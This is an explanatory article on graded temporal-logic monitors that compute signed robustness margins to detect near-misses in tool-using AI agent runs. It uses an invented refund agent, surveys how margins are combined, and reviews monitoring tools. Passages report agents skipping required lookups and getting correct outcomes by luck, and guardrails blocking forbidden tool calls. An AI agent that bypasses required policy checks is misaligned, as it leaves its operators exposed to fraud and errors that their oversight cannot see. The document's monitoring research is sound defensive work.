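# Graded temporal logic monitors for measuring near-misses in AI agent trajectories

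## Temporal rules, agent trajectories and what counts as a near-miss

A temporal logic monitor is a program that checks a record of behaviour against rules about order and timing, such as "no refund before the customer confirms" or "a reply within the hour". Software engineers and business process analysts have long used such monitors, which usually give a yes-or-no result. A graded monitor returns a number called the margin, which is positive if the behaviour kept the rule and negative if it broke it. The size of the margin shows by how much the behaviour kept or broke the rule. Margins come from control engineering and robotics, where a rule may concern a robot's distance from an obstacle.

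AI agents that call software tools also leave ordered, timed records, and the people who run them have reason to care about runs that barely ended well. Graded monitors look like a natural way to find those runs, but so far this is mostly a proposal. The agent monitors that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 mainly return verdicts, weighted scores or predicted probabilities, and no published study appears to have used signed margins to measure near-misses in tool-using language-model agents.

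### Agents, trajectories and monitors

A tool-using agent is a language model whose output can cause software to run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) splits such a system into a language model, a tool runner and a runtime that connects them. The runtime scans the model's output for tool calls, which are requests to do things such as issue a refund or read a file. It passes each call to the tool runner and adds the result to the model's input, so the result can affect what the model writes next.

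A trajectory, which logicians call a trace, is the time-ordered record of one run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), it consists of the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. The paper's monitors read only this record, not the model's internal reasoning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each tool call as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. Positions are enough to check rules about order, but a rule with a deadline in minutes also needs clock times.

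A monitor evaluates a specification, which is a rule written in a formal language, on a finished or unfinished trajectory. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a monitor as a program that maps the inputs and outputs so far to a value, which can be a verdict or a number. A labelling function must first turn raw log entries into the events and quantities used in the rule, such as "refund issued, order B, $290".

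*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts monitoring with model checking, a form of verification that examines every possible execution of a system and therefore needs a precise model of it. A monitor checks only the executions it receives, either live (online monitoring) or from a recording (offline monitoring). Monitoring can therefore be used on a language model even though nobody can write down how the model works, but a clean result covers only the run that was checked.

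One could instead give the log to another language model and ask whether the agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tried this with agents that planned deliveries, cooked in a text game and ran simulated science experiments. The judges became less accurate as the relevant events got further apart and as the number of rules grew. Small models that only labelled events, paired with a temporal monitor that checked their order, matched or beat much larger models acting as judges.

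### Four temporal operators

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. A formula starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of the trace. It combines them using logical connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and temporal operators, which refer to later or earlier steps.

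Pnueli's traces are infinite, which suits an operating system better than a customer-service conversation. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, keeps the syntax but applies it to traces that have a last step. The table follows that paper's definitions for the three forward-looking operators. For "once", it follows *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser game where players cast spells by making temporal formulas true.

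| Operator | True at step *i* when | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| always φ, written G φ | φ holds at every step from *i* to the last | Total refunds never exceed $500 |
| eventually φ, written F φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step | The agent closes the ticket before the run ends |
| φ until ψ, written φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* (*i* or later), and φ holds at every step from *i* up to, but not including, *j* | No refund until the customer confirms |
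| once φ, written O φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some earlier step | The agent has already looked this order up |

The operator "until" is stricter than the English word because it requires the second condition to happen eventually. If the customer never confirms, the rule in the table fails even when the agent refunds nothing. A policy author who does not want this can use "weak until", which also accepts a run where the first condition lasts to the end. Elkoussy and Perez include both operators.

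De Giacomo and Vardi point out another problem with finite traces. On an infinite trace, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step, since no step follows it. A rule that the agent must "always eventually notify" would therefore test only the final log entry. The conditional form, "always, if a refund happens then eventually a notification follows", keeps its intended meaning.

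"Once" is worth including because so many agent policies allow an action only if something else has happened first. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the rules in the documents that accompany packaged agent skills, lists as a typical constraint that the agent may take an action only after a specific check. Kekatos and colleagues define five general obligations of this form, in which a risky action, such as deleting data or moving money, requires an approval at some earlier point.

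### A refund agent and its four rules

Consider an invented customer-service agent. At minute 0 it looks up order A. At minute 5 it refunds A for $180, and at minute 20 it refunds order B for $290. At minute 52 it notifies the customer of both refunds. Order A is 12 days old and order B is 20 days old. The company has four rules, in which *o* stands for any order:

- R1: total refunds never exceed $500. G(total ≤ 500)
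- R2: refunded orders are at most 30 days old. G(refund(*o*) → age(*o*) ≤ 30)
- R3: a notification follows each refund within 60 minutes. G(refund(*o*) → F≤60 notify(*o*))
- R4: the agent looks up each order before refunding it. G(refund(*o*) → O lookup(*o*))

The refunds add up to $470, so R1 holds. Both orders are recent enough for R2. The customer heard about A after 47 minutes and about B after 32, which satisfies R3. R4 holds for A but fails for B because the agent never looked up B. R4 concerns procedure, while R1 to R3 are outcome rules about how much money went out, for which orders, and whether the customer learned of it in time.

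These formulas go slightly beyond the basic logic. R3 needs a time window on its operator because its deadline is in minutes, and R2 to R4 need a variable *o* that ranges over orders. Metric first-order temporal logic, which Kekatos and colleagues use, provides both. Without *o*, R4 would require only that some lookup happened before each refund, so the lookup of A at minute 0 would satisfy the rule for the refund of B. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting a rule's author restrict each past operator to events that share a resource, such as an order.

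### Verdicts while the run is still going

The finite-trace definitions assume a complete trace, but a live monitor has only the beginning of one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives this as the reason finite-trace logic alone does not suit run-time monitoring. Bauer and colleagues handle incomplete traces with three verdicts. A rule is violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

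Their argument for a third value also applies to the refund agent's rule "no refund until the customer confirms". A refund before any confirmation permanently violates the rule, and a confirmation before any refund permanently satisfies it. Until one of these happens, a monitor limited to yes and no would have to report either a failure that has not happened or a success that is not yet guaranteed.

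"Undecided" covers a lot of ground, however. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, work with business processes, which do end, and they divide it in two. A rule is temporarily satisfied if it would hold were the run to stop now, though later events could break it. It is temporarily violated if it would fail were the run to stop now, though later events could repair it. Applied to the refund run, this gives:

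| Minute | Event | R1 and R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up A | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| 5 | Refund A, $180 | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied |
| 20 | Refund B, $290 | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | violated |
| 52 | Notify customer of both | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | violated |
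| End | | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

R4 fails at minute 20 and stays failed. Looking up B at minute 21 would be sensible, but the lookup would still come after the refund. R3 is useful in a live run because it has a deadline. Without one, a missing notification could always still arrive, and Elkoussy and Perez check rules of that kind only after the run is over. With the 60-minute limit, a monitor could have reported a violation as soon as minute 65 passed without a notification to the customer about A.

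R1 stays undecided until the end, because one more refund of over $30 would break it. A "never" rule stays undecided in this way as long as nothing breaks it. The verdict is therefore the same at minute 0, with nothing spent, as at minute 20, with $470 spent.

### Four senses of near-miss

In a much more routine run than the refund run, the agent looks up two orders, each a week old, refunds $20 for each, notifies the customer a minute later and stops. R1, R2 and R3 hold in both runs, so a monitor that reports only yes or no for each rule gives the same three answers for both. The runs may still differ in four ways, each of which could arguably be called a "near-miss".

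The most literal kind of near-miss is a small margin. The refund run ended $30 below the spending limit and 10 days inside the age limit, and the notification about A arrived with 13 minutes to spare. A yes-or-no verdict records only which side of the threshold each number fell on. Signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, also records how far from the threshold it fell. Its robustness value measures the degree to which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains.

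An agent can also skip a check and get the right outcome by luck, even when no number is near a limit. The agent refunded B without looking it up, and B happened to be 20 days old. If B had been 45 days old, the agent would not have found out. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this pattern on an airline benchmark and uses "near-miss" and "latent failure" as synonyms for it. In one of its illustrations, a customer asks a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost all agents work out the payment without retrieving the customer's record. If the customer is honest, the final booking is correct and an evaluation that compares the final database with the expected one passes the run, but a customer who lied would also get the discount.

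For each call that alters the system's state, their test checks whether an earlier read-only call supplied the facts the policy depends on. Any read-only call that would supply those facts counts. R4 as written above is cruder, because it would fail even if the agent had learned B's age by listing all of the customer's orders with their dates, unless the labelling function counted that listing as a lookup. R1 to R3 cannot detect the omission, since none of them mentions lookups.

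Blocked attempts are a third kind of near-miss. Suppose that at minute 30 the agent had also requested a $90 refund for order C, and a guardrail had refused it. The executed refunds would still total $470 and R1 would still hold, although the agent had tried to bring the total to $560. Whoever writes a rule chooses whether it applies to attempts or to effects. Such attempts are common. Sankar and colleagues put a checker between five Qwen models and the tools of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark covering retail, airline and telecom tasks. The checker stopped 1,702 calls and let through none that the policy forbids, so a monitor that read only the executed calls would have found no violations.

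The raw count of stopped calls overstates the danger, though. The 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation are worrying, but another 551 were invalid calls, nearly all from telecom agents calling tools that belonged to the customer's own device. Those look more like clumsy errors than narrowly avoided harm. Blocking also changes how a skipped check should count. If a guardrail had refused the refund of B because the agent had skipped a lookup, the result would have been a refused request instead of a lucky outcome.

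Finally, a run can pass through a moment when a violation was likely but did not happen. Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as one that estimates the probability of a given pattern, such as a violation, within the next few steps. The monitor can do this by sampling several continuations from the model and counting how many contain the pattern. If seven of ten continuations sampled after minute 20 had included another refund of more than $30, the estimated chance of breaking R1 would have been 70%, whereas the final verdict on R1 covers only the continuation that took place. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead reduces the agent's situation to a finite set of symbolic states, estimates from past runs how often one state leads to another, and raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold.

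This differs from having a small margin, and either can occur without the other. If the agent has $30 left and no further orders to discuss, it is close to the limit but in little danger of crossing it. The danger may be considerable when a customer is demanding $900 for a television, even if the agent has the whole $500 left and the margin is therefore at its widest.

A workable definition of a near-miss is a trajectory that broke none of the outcome rules but came close to breaking one by a stated measure. Anyone who reports a count of near-misses therefore has to name the measure. "Latent failure" can then refer to the narrower case in which the agent skipped a check and the outcome was acceptable by luck. The refund run is a near-miss because its margins were small, and it is also a latent failure because of order B.

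Adding R4 to the outcome rules detects the skipped lookup as a plain violation, but it doesn't help with the other three senses of near-miss. Replacing the verdicts with a compliance score doesn't help much either. Elkoussy and Perez use this score, the weighted share of rules that a trajectory obeyed, to grade agents between 0 and 1. With equal weights on the four rules, the refund run scores 0.75, and it would score the same if the two refunds had totaled $12.

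## Calculating a margin from numerical records

Signal temporal logic works on the recorded amounts, so it keeps the information that verdicts and compliance scores lose. It uses the same temporal operators as linear temporal logic, and engineers apply it mainly to physical systems such as vehicles, circuits and medical devices.

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) worked out how to compute a margin for metric temporal logic, which is closely related to signal temporal logic. In *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013) give the same arithmetic for signal temporal logic, building on work that two of them published in 2010.

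### From one threshold to a whole rule

Every formula is built from threshold predicates, which are comparisons such as total ≤ 500. The margin of a predicate at one moment is the distance from the number to the threshold, negative if the number violates the predicate. For total ≤ 500 this is 500 − total, so a total of $470 has a margin of $30 and a total of $520 has a margin of −$20. Fixed rules then combine these margins, from the innermost part of the formula outwards.

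| Formula | Margin at step *i* |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ | the smallest margin of φ from step *i* on |
| eventually φ | the largest margin of φ from step *i* on |
| φ until ψ | for each step *j* from *i* on, the smaller of ψ's margin at *j* and φ's smallest margin before *j*; then the largest of these results |

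"And" takes the minimum because it fails as soon as either part fails. "Always" is a long "and" over the steps of the trajectory, and "eventually" is a long "or". A time window on an operator restricts which steps count.

As an example of "until", suppose an agent pays refunds from a float that must stay at or above $50 until a top-up brings it to at least $200. The log shows balances of $80, $65 and $230. The monitor evaluates each step as the possible moment of the top-up. The first balance is $120 short of $200 and the second is $135 short, so those steps get values of −120 and −135. The third balance is $30 over, and the two earlier balances were $30 and $15 above the $50 floor, so the third step gets the smallest of these numbers, 15. The margin is the largest of the three values, $15. It comes from the $65 balance, which was the closest the agent got to breaking the rule.

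Papers define "until" slightly differently. Donzé and colleagues require the first condition to still hold when the second comes true. That makes no difference to the float, but it would matter for a rule that the balance stay below $200 until it reaches $200. No balance meets both conditions at once, so this rule could never have a positive margin under their definition.

R1 caps total refunds at $500. The totals at minutes 0, 5, 20 and 52 are $0, $180, $470 and $470, so the distances to the limit are $500, $320, $30 and $30. The "always" operator takes the smallest distance, which gives R1 a margin of $30.

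R2 is a conditional rule. If the agent refunds an order, the order must be at most 30 days old. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its margin is the larger of ψ's margin and the negative of φ's margin. A refund is an event with no obvious distance to measure, and the simplest treatment gives it a margin of plus infinity when it happens and minus infinity when it does not. At steps without a refund, the conditional therefore has a margin of plus infinity and never sets the minimum. At a refund, its margin is 30 minus the order's age in days, which is 18 days for order A and 10 days for order B.

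R2 must also hold for every order. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extend the arithmetic to variables. A rule of the form "there is an order such that" has a margin equal to the largest margin over the orders, so a rule of the form "for every order" has a margin equal to the smallest. R2 therefore has a margin of 10 days.

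### What the margin guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the margin is sound, meaning that its sign matches the verdict whenever it is not zero. A margin of zero does not determine the verdict. Refunds totaling exactly $500 satisfy "at most $500" and violate "less than $500", but the margin is zero in both cases because the distance to the boundary does not depend on whether the rule allows the boundary value itself.

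Their other result is that disturbing a record does not change its verdict if the largest difference this makes at any moment is smaller than the size of the margin. On a plot, the disturbed curve stays inside a tube around the original curve, with the size of the margin as its radius. Fainekos and Pappas motivate this with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it only barely, and fails when they add a little noise.

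The guarantee covers errors in the recorded values. The errors can occur at every step and differ from step to step, provided each is smaller than the margin. For R1, if the true running total was always within $30 of the logged one, R1 really held.

The $30 margin applies to the running total, which is the quantity in the predicate, not to each refund separately. If the log understated both refunds by $20, each error would be below $30, but the true total would be $510 and R1 would have failed.

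The guarantee also requires the timestamps to stay fixed. Fainekos and Pappas compare a record only with others that have the same timing, so their margin doesn't cover late notifications, which need a separate timing margin. It also doesn't cover extra events. If the agent had also refunded $5 on a 45-day-old order, R2 would have failed, however large its margin was on the other two orders.

The theorem compares finished records. Predicting what the system would have done under slightly different conditions also requires a bound on how much the records could differ. Fainekos and Pappas state that if nearby starting conditions of a physical system always lead to records within some distance δ of each other, and the margin exceeds δ, then all of those records satisfy the rule. Engineers can often derive such a δ from equations of motion, but there is no comparable bound for a language-model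 agent, where one reworded message can lead to a different tool call. A $30 margin therefore describes only the run it was calculated from and does not measure the agent's tolerance to changes in its input.

The margin can also be smaller than the true distance from violation. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a reading that stays at 0 when the rule requires it to be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the reading would have to move by 2 to break the rule. But the margin is calculated from each range separately, and the distance to the nearest edge is 1 in both, so the margin is 1. This error is conservative, and Fainekos and Pappas prove that the margin is exact for satisfied rules that use only "and" and "always". R1 is such a rule, so its $30 margin is the true distance.

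### Dollars and days

Suppose the company wants one number for R1 and R2 together. "And" takes the smaller margin, which is 10, but comparing 30 dollars with 10 days treats a dollar as equal to a day. If the log recorded amounts in thousands of dollars, R1's margin would be 0.03 and would become the minimum, even though the agent had done nothing differently. Chalupa and colleagues note that the standard arithmetic for signal temporal logic has always had this limitation, and they suggest first removing the units by dividing each quantity by a known operating bound.

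The natural bounds here are the limits in the rules. Dividing by them gives R1 a margin of 30/500 = 0.06 and R2 a margin of 10/30 = 0.33. The pair scores the lower value, 0.06, which means the agent came within 6% of the spending limit.

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the verdict is still correct. The disturbance guarantee also still holds, but in the new units. Both rules remain satisfied if every recorded quantity shifts by less than 6% of its limit, which is $30 for the total and 1.8 days for the ages. R2 on its own would tolerate shifts of nearly 10 days, but the joint score has only one radius, which R1 determines.

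The choice of divisor is a judgment, and it can change which rule appears to have the smaller margin. If the company divided R2's margin by the range of order ages it handles, say 0 to 365 days, R2 would score about 0.03 and replace R1 as the rule with the smaller margin. Some limits can't be used as divisors, such as the limit of zero in a rule that allows no unpaid invoices. Anyone who publishes normalized margins should also publish the divisors, since a margin of 0.06 can't be interpreted without its divisor.

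### What the minimum leaves out

The pair would still score 0.06 if both orders had been one day old, because the minimum depends on one rule at one moment and masks everything else. It also masks repeated violations, so an agent that refunds ten 40-day-old orders has the same R2 margin, −10 days, as an agent that refunds one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They point out that a rule with five parts, each with margin 1, gets the same score as a rule with one part at 1 and the rest at 10. They study robot training, where improving only one of several equally bad parts earns no credit.

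*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) shows masking over time with a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The car returns to its lane in one maneuver and never does in another, but both maneuvers get the same margin on the lane-keeping rule because the car strays equally far from the lane. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticizes the margin because a single glitch and repeated violations can get the same value.

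Whether masking is a fault depends on what the score is used for. The worst moment of the worst rule is exactly what someone needs to tell whether anything in a run came close to going wrong, but it isn't enough to compare how often two agents come close. The monitor already computes much of the missing information, because it has to find a margin for every rule at every step before it can take a minimum. With some extra storage and no new mathematics, it could keep 0.06 for R1 and 0.33 for R2 beside the joint score, along with R1's whole series of 1.00, 0.64, 0.06 and 0.06.

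### Other ways to combine margins

Researchers have mostly replaced the minimum and maximum instead, using functions that depend on more of the data. The table shows the results of applying some of these functions to the normalized margins of R1 and R2.

| Way of combining 0.06 and 0.33 | Score | Does the sign always give the verdict? | Is every smaller disturbance harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.06 | yes | yes |
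| Plain average | 0.20 | no | no |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.19 | yes | no |
| Smoothed minimum | 0.05 | no | not in general |

A plain average lets good results offset bad ones. If the agent refunded three orders aged 12, 20 and 40 days, the margins would be 18, 10 and −10 days. Their average is 6 days, a positive score for a run that broke R2. *Average-based Robustness* (2019) reports this defect in an earlier averaged version for discrete signals. Users of that version had to add constraints to be sure that a positive score meant success.

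*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) corrects the sign of the score by using separate formulas for success and failure. If every margin is positive, the method adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. For the refund run, that gives √(1.06 × 1.33) − 1 = 0.19. If any margin is zero or negative, the method sets the positive ones to zero and takes the ordinary average, so positive margins cannot cancel negative ones. The paper proves that this score is sound, and *Average-based Robustness* extends the proof to continuous time.

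This method reduces masking. If both orders were one day old, the score would rise from 0.19 to 0.44, while the minimum would stay at 0.06. But the score no longer guarantees how large a disturbance the rules can withstand. Under such a guarantee, a score of 0.19 would mean that spending could rise by 19% of its limit, or $95, but R1 breaks after another $30. Averaging also makes violations look smaller. Halder and colleagues apply another averaging method, the power mean, to one rule broken by 100 and another kept by 0.1. The result is −50, which understates how badly the first rule failed.

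Smoothing serves a different purpose. Many optimization methods need a function whose slope changes gradually, and the slope of a minimum jumps when a different rule becomes the smallest. A common replacement for the maximum is

max_β(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(e^(βx) + e^(βy)),

and the matching minimum is min_β(x, y) = −max_β(−x, −y). Larger values of β bring both closer to the true maximum and minimum but make them less smooth. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) notes that this approximation gives up soundness.

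The smoothed minimum is too low, especially when several values are nearly tied. R1's four normalized margins are 1.00, 0.64, 0.06 and 0.06, and with β = 10 their smoothed minimum is about −0.009, so a rule that the agent kept gets a negative score. With β = 100 it is 0.053. The smoothed maximum is too high. If a rule offers two alternatives and the agent misses each by 0.05, the score at β = 10 is about +0.02, even though the agent broke the rule. The error can grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a value of β that works on short conversations may fail on long ones.

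Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no formula for "and" can avoid the trade-off, because none can be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent, which means that combining equal margins returns the same margin. Suppose one rule's margin is exactly 0 and the other's is positive. The score must then be 0, because it has to change sign when the first margin does. So if both margins start at 0, raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. If the score is smooth, its initial rate of change must also be zero when both margins rise together. Idempotence contradicts this, because it requires that raising both margins by a small amount raises the score by that amount.

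A measure must therefore give up at least one of these properties. The 2021 study describes a later smooth measure that is sound and so, by this proof, cannot be idempotent. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues build another by multiplying margins instead of taking their minimum, so combining two rules with equal margins no longer returns that margin. In their tests, the products overflowed the computer's number range.

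They also found an error in a published method that adds up scores over time to reward a system for satisfying a rule for longer. Their counterexample has three readings, 1, 3 and −5, and the rule "it is not the case that x stays at or above 0 until it reaches 2". The second reading reaches 2 with no negative reading before it, so the "until" holds and the rule is broken. The positive part of the rule's score should therefore be 0, but the method gives 8 because it adds the shortfalls of 1 and 7 at the steps where x was below 2. It should not count these shortfalls, since a single successful step was enough to satisfy the "until".

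Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues then compared eleven scoring methods on falsification, the search for inputs that make a simulated system break its rule. The only feedback the optimizer gets from each simulation is the score, which it uses to pick the next input. The table gives the number of simulations before the first failure for three of the methods.

| Simulated system | Minimum and maximum | Verdict only | Smoothed sums over time |
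|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 65 | 205 | none found |
| Fuel controller | 43 | 63 | none found |
| Projectile | 26 | 127 | none found |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 55 | 178 | none found |
| The same with more controls | 352 | 560 | none found |

The verdict-only method gave every success the same positive score and every failure the same negative score. Its slower searches are decent evidence that the size of a margin contains useful information about how close a system is to failing, at least in physical simulations. In a second set of tests with ten repetitions each, the verdict-only method never found a failure on the hardest rule, while the standard margin found one in eight of ten attempts. But the verdict-only method was faster on some easier rules, and no method was best on every rule. The method that sums scores over time kept returning positive values and found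 no failures, possibly because it is unsound.

The plain minimum, with each rule's margin stored separately, seems the better choice for counting near-misses. It is the only option in the earlier table that keeps both guarantees, and counting does not require smooth slopes. Smoothness matters more when an optimizer uses the margin as a training signal.

One alternative is to make the logic more expressive without changing the arithmetic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues add an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window, even if that time is not continuous. For example, an electrical standard they cite allows voltage above 1.7 times the nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. A support desk might similarly require its queue to stay at ten customers or fewer for at least 45 minutes of every hour. They prove that the sign of their margin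 still shows whether the rule was satisfied. But the rule's author has to choose a total duration, and the method assumes evenly spaced samples, so an agent's log has to be resampled first.

Halder and colleagues keep the minimum and maximum too, but change the predicate. Their distance is a weighted combination of how far a value is beyond its threshold and how long it stays there. In the driving example, this distinguishes the car that returns to its lane from the one that does not. It also preserves soundness, but the result is no longer a plain number of meters or dollars.

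### Margins for an unfinished run

Before a run ends, a monitor can often bound its final margin. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that tracks an interval containing every margin the run could still end with.

For an "always" rule, the upper end is the smallest margin so far, because later steps can lower the minimum but not raise it. After minute 20 the refund agent has spent $470, so R1 can end with a margin of at most $30. The lower end depends on what further refunds are possible. If nothing limits them, it is minus infinity. If only one more refund of at most $300 is possible, the total could reach $770 and the lower end is −$270. The next table applies this one-refund assumption throughout the run.

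| Point in the run | Lowest possible R1 margin | Highest possible R1 margin |
|---|---|---|
| After minute 0 | $200 | $500 |
| After minute 5 | $20 | $320 |
| After minute 20 | −$270 | $30 |
| After minute 52 | −$270 | $30 |
| End | $30 | $30 |

Under the verdicts described earlier, R1 stayed "temporarily satisfied" from minute 0 until the end, while the upper end of its interval fell from $500 to $30. The verdict can also be read from the interval. If the whole interval is above zero, no allowed continuation can break the rule. If it is all below zero, no allowed continuation can repair it. If zero lies inside the interval, the verdict is still open.

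The table also shows how much the interval depends on the assumption about the future. After minute 0 the interval runs from $200 to $500, so a monitor would declare R1 permanently safe. The actual margin was $30, because the agent later made two refunds and the assumption allowed only one. The early verdict would be justified if software enforced the one-refund limit, for example through a payment tool that rejects any second refund, but not if the limit were only a guess about what the agent usually does.

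"Eventually" rules work the opposite way, because later steps can only raise a maximum. The best margin so far is the lower end of the range, and the upper end depends on what might still happen.

### Software that computes margins

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a Python library that turns signal temporal logic formulas into monitors for live or recorded data. For R1, a user would supply the formula and the time-value pairs (0, 0), (5, 180), (20, 470) and (52, 470), and by the library's definitions the result is 30. In the paper's example, a controller's output must never exceed 1.1. One run stays just below the limit and has a margin of +0.048, while another exceeds it and has a margin of −0.198. The library also connects to the Robot Operating System and to the simulation software MATLAB/Simulink.

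For live monitoring, RTAMT delays evaluation instead of using intervals. If a rule refers to events up to five seconds ahead, the library waits five seconds and then evaluates an equivalent rule about the past. "If a request arrives, a grant follows within five seconds" becomes "if a request arrived exactly five seconds ago, there has been a grant since". The result is exact but five seconds late. Rules that refer only to the past need no delay, so a user could restate R1 as "the total has never exceeded $500 so far" and read the current margin after every refund.

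Breach, a MATLAB toolbox, implements an algorithm by Donzé and colleagues that runs in time proportional to the number of recorded points. Much of its speed comes from keeping only a short list of candidates when it finds the maximum over a moving time window. It deletes an old value as soon as a larger one arrives, because the old value can never be the maximum again. Donzé and colleagues found Breach faster than S-TaLiRo, the only other tool they knew of that computed margins in continuous time. Chalupa and colleagues have a prototype for a richer logic with variables that range over times and values.

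The tools fill the gaps between log entries differently, which can matter for agents. The algorithm in Breach draws straight lines between points, which suits temperatures and speeds. In its continuous-time mode, RTAMT holds each value until the next one arrives, which suits a refund total that jumps. Suppose a rule requires refunds to stay below $300 for the first 15 minutes, and the log shows a total of $180 at minute 5 and $470 at minute 20. The total was still $180 at minute 15, so the rule held with $120 to spare. A straight line between the two entries would put the total at about $373 at minute 15, and the rule would appear to fail by about $73.

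In any of these tools, the standard margin for a conditional rule can hide a large shortfall. Suppose that refunds above $250 require a deposit of at least $100, and the agent refunds $251 to a customer with no deposit. The standard margin is −$1, because a refund one dollar smaller would not have needed a deposit, but the deposit is $100 short. RTAMT supports a variant of the logic in which the user marks some quantities as inputs and the margin measures only changes to the others. With the refund amount marked as an input, the margin would be −$100.

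The same variant shows which rules a run never tested. If no refund exceeds $250, the deposit rule holds whatever the deposit is, and its margin is plus infinity. R2 has an infinite margin even under the standard arithmetic when an agent refunds nothing. Anyone averaging R2 margins over many runs has to exclude these runs and count them separately, because a single one makes the average infinite.

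## Giving tool calls a distance from violation

R1 and R2 set limits on a dollar total and an age, but R3 and R4, like most rules for tool-using agents, concern events, which either happen or do not. If an event counts as plus infinity when it occurs and minus infinity otherwise, the margins for these rules contain no more information than a verdict. R3 has a margin of plus infinity whether the customer heard about the refund after one minute or 59, and R4 has a margin of minus infinity whether the agent skipped one lookup or ten.

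Researchers have also graded rules about events using minutes, edits, partial truth values, rankings, learned similarity and weighted counts. Only the weighted count, AgentLTL's compliance score, comes from research on tool-using language models, and applying the others to agents is a proposal.

### Time robustness

Time robustness measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues) traces the idea to a 2010 definition by Donzé and Maler that shifts an entire recording at once. Rodionova and colleagues later let the separate signals in a recording shift by different amounts. R3 needs a finer definition, because moving the whole refund run an hour later would leave every gap between a refund and its notification unchanged. The 2026 definition by Silvetti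 and colleagues works on timestamped events and lets each event shift separately.

Suppose a rule says that after an event at time t, another event must follow between *a* and *b* minutes later. If the second event comes at time u, its slack is

- b − (u − t), if a = 0;
- the smaller of (u − t) − a and b − (u − t), if a > 0.

The margin of "eventually φ within the window" is the largest value given by any later event, where an event's value is the smaller of φ's margin at that event and the slack. The other operators follow the usual minimum and maximum rules, and the events themselves still have margins of plus or minus infinity.

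In the refund run, the notification left 13 minutes of slack for A and 28 for B. The "always" operator takes the smaller value, so R3 has a margin of 13 minutes. A rule can also set both an earliest and a latest time. Suppose an agent must wait at least 10 minutes but no more than 20 before retrying a failed payment. A retry after 17 minutes is 7 minutes from being too early and 3 from being too late, so the margin is 3 minutes.

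Time robustness gives late and missing notifications different values. R3's margin would have been −5 minutes if the customer had heard about both refunds at minute 70, but minus infinity if the customer had never heard, because no shift in timing can create an event. For the same reason, time robustness doesn't help with R4, which has no deadline and fails because a lookup is absent.

Silvetti and colleagues prove that a positive margin means the rule held, a negative margin means it failed, and a margin of zero leaves the result undecided. They also prove that timestamp errors can't change the verdict if their sizes add up to less than the margin and the events stay in the same order. This guarantee tolerates less error than the one for numerical margins, which allows every reading to be off by almost the full margin. If A's refund actually came 7 minutes earlier than logged and its notification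 7 minutes later, each error is below the 13-minute margin, but together they widen the gap to 61 minutes and R3 fails.

The bound is also conservative. Shifts within the margin are certain to be harmless, but many larger shifts are harmless too. For example, if both refunds and the notification had happened half an hour later, the shifts would add up to 90 minutes and R3 would still hold.

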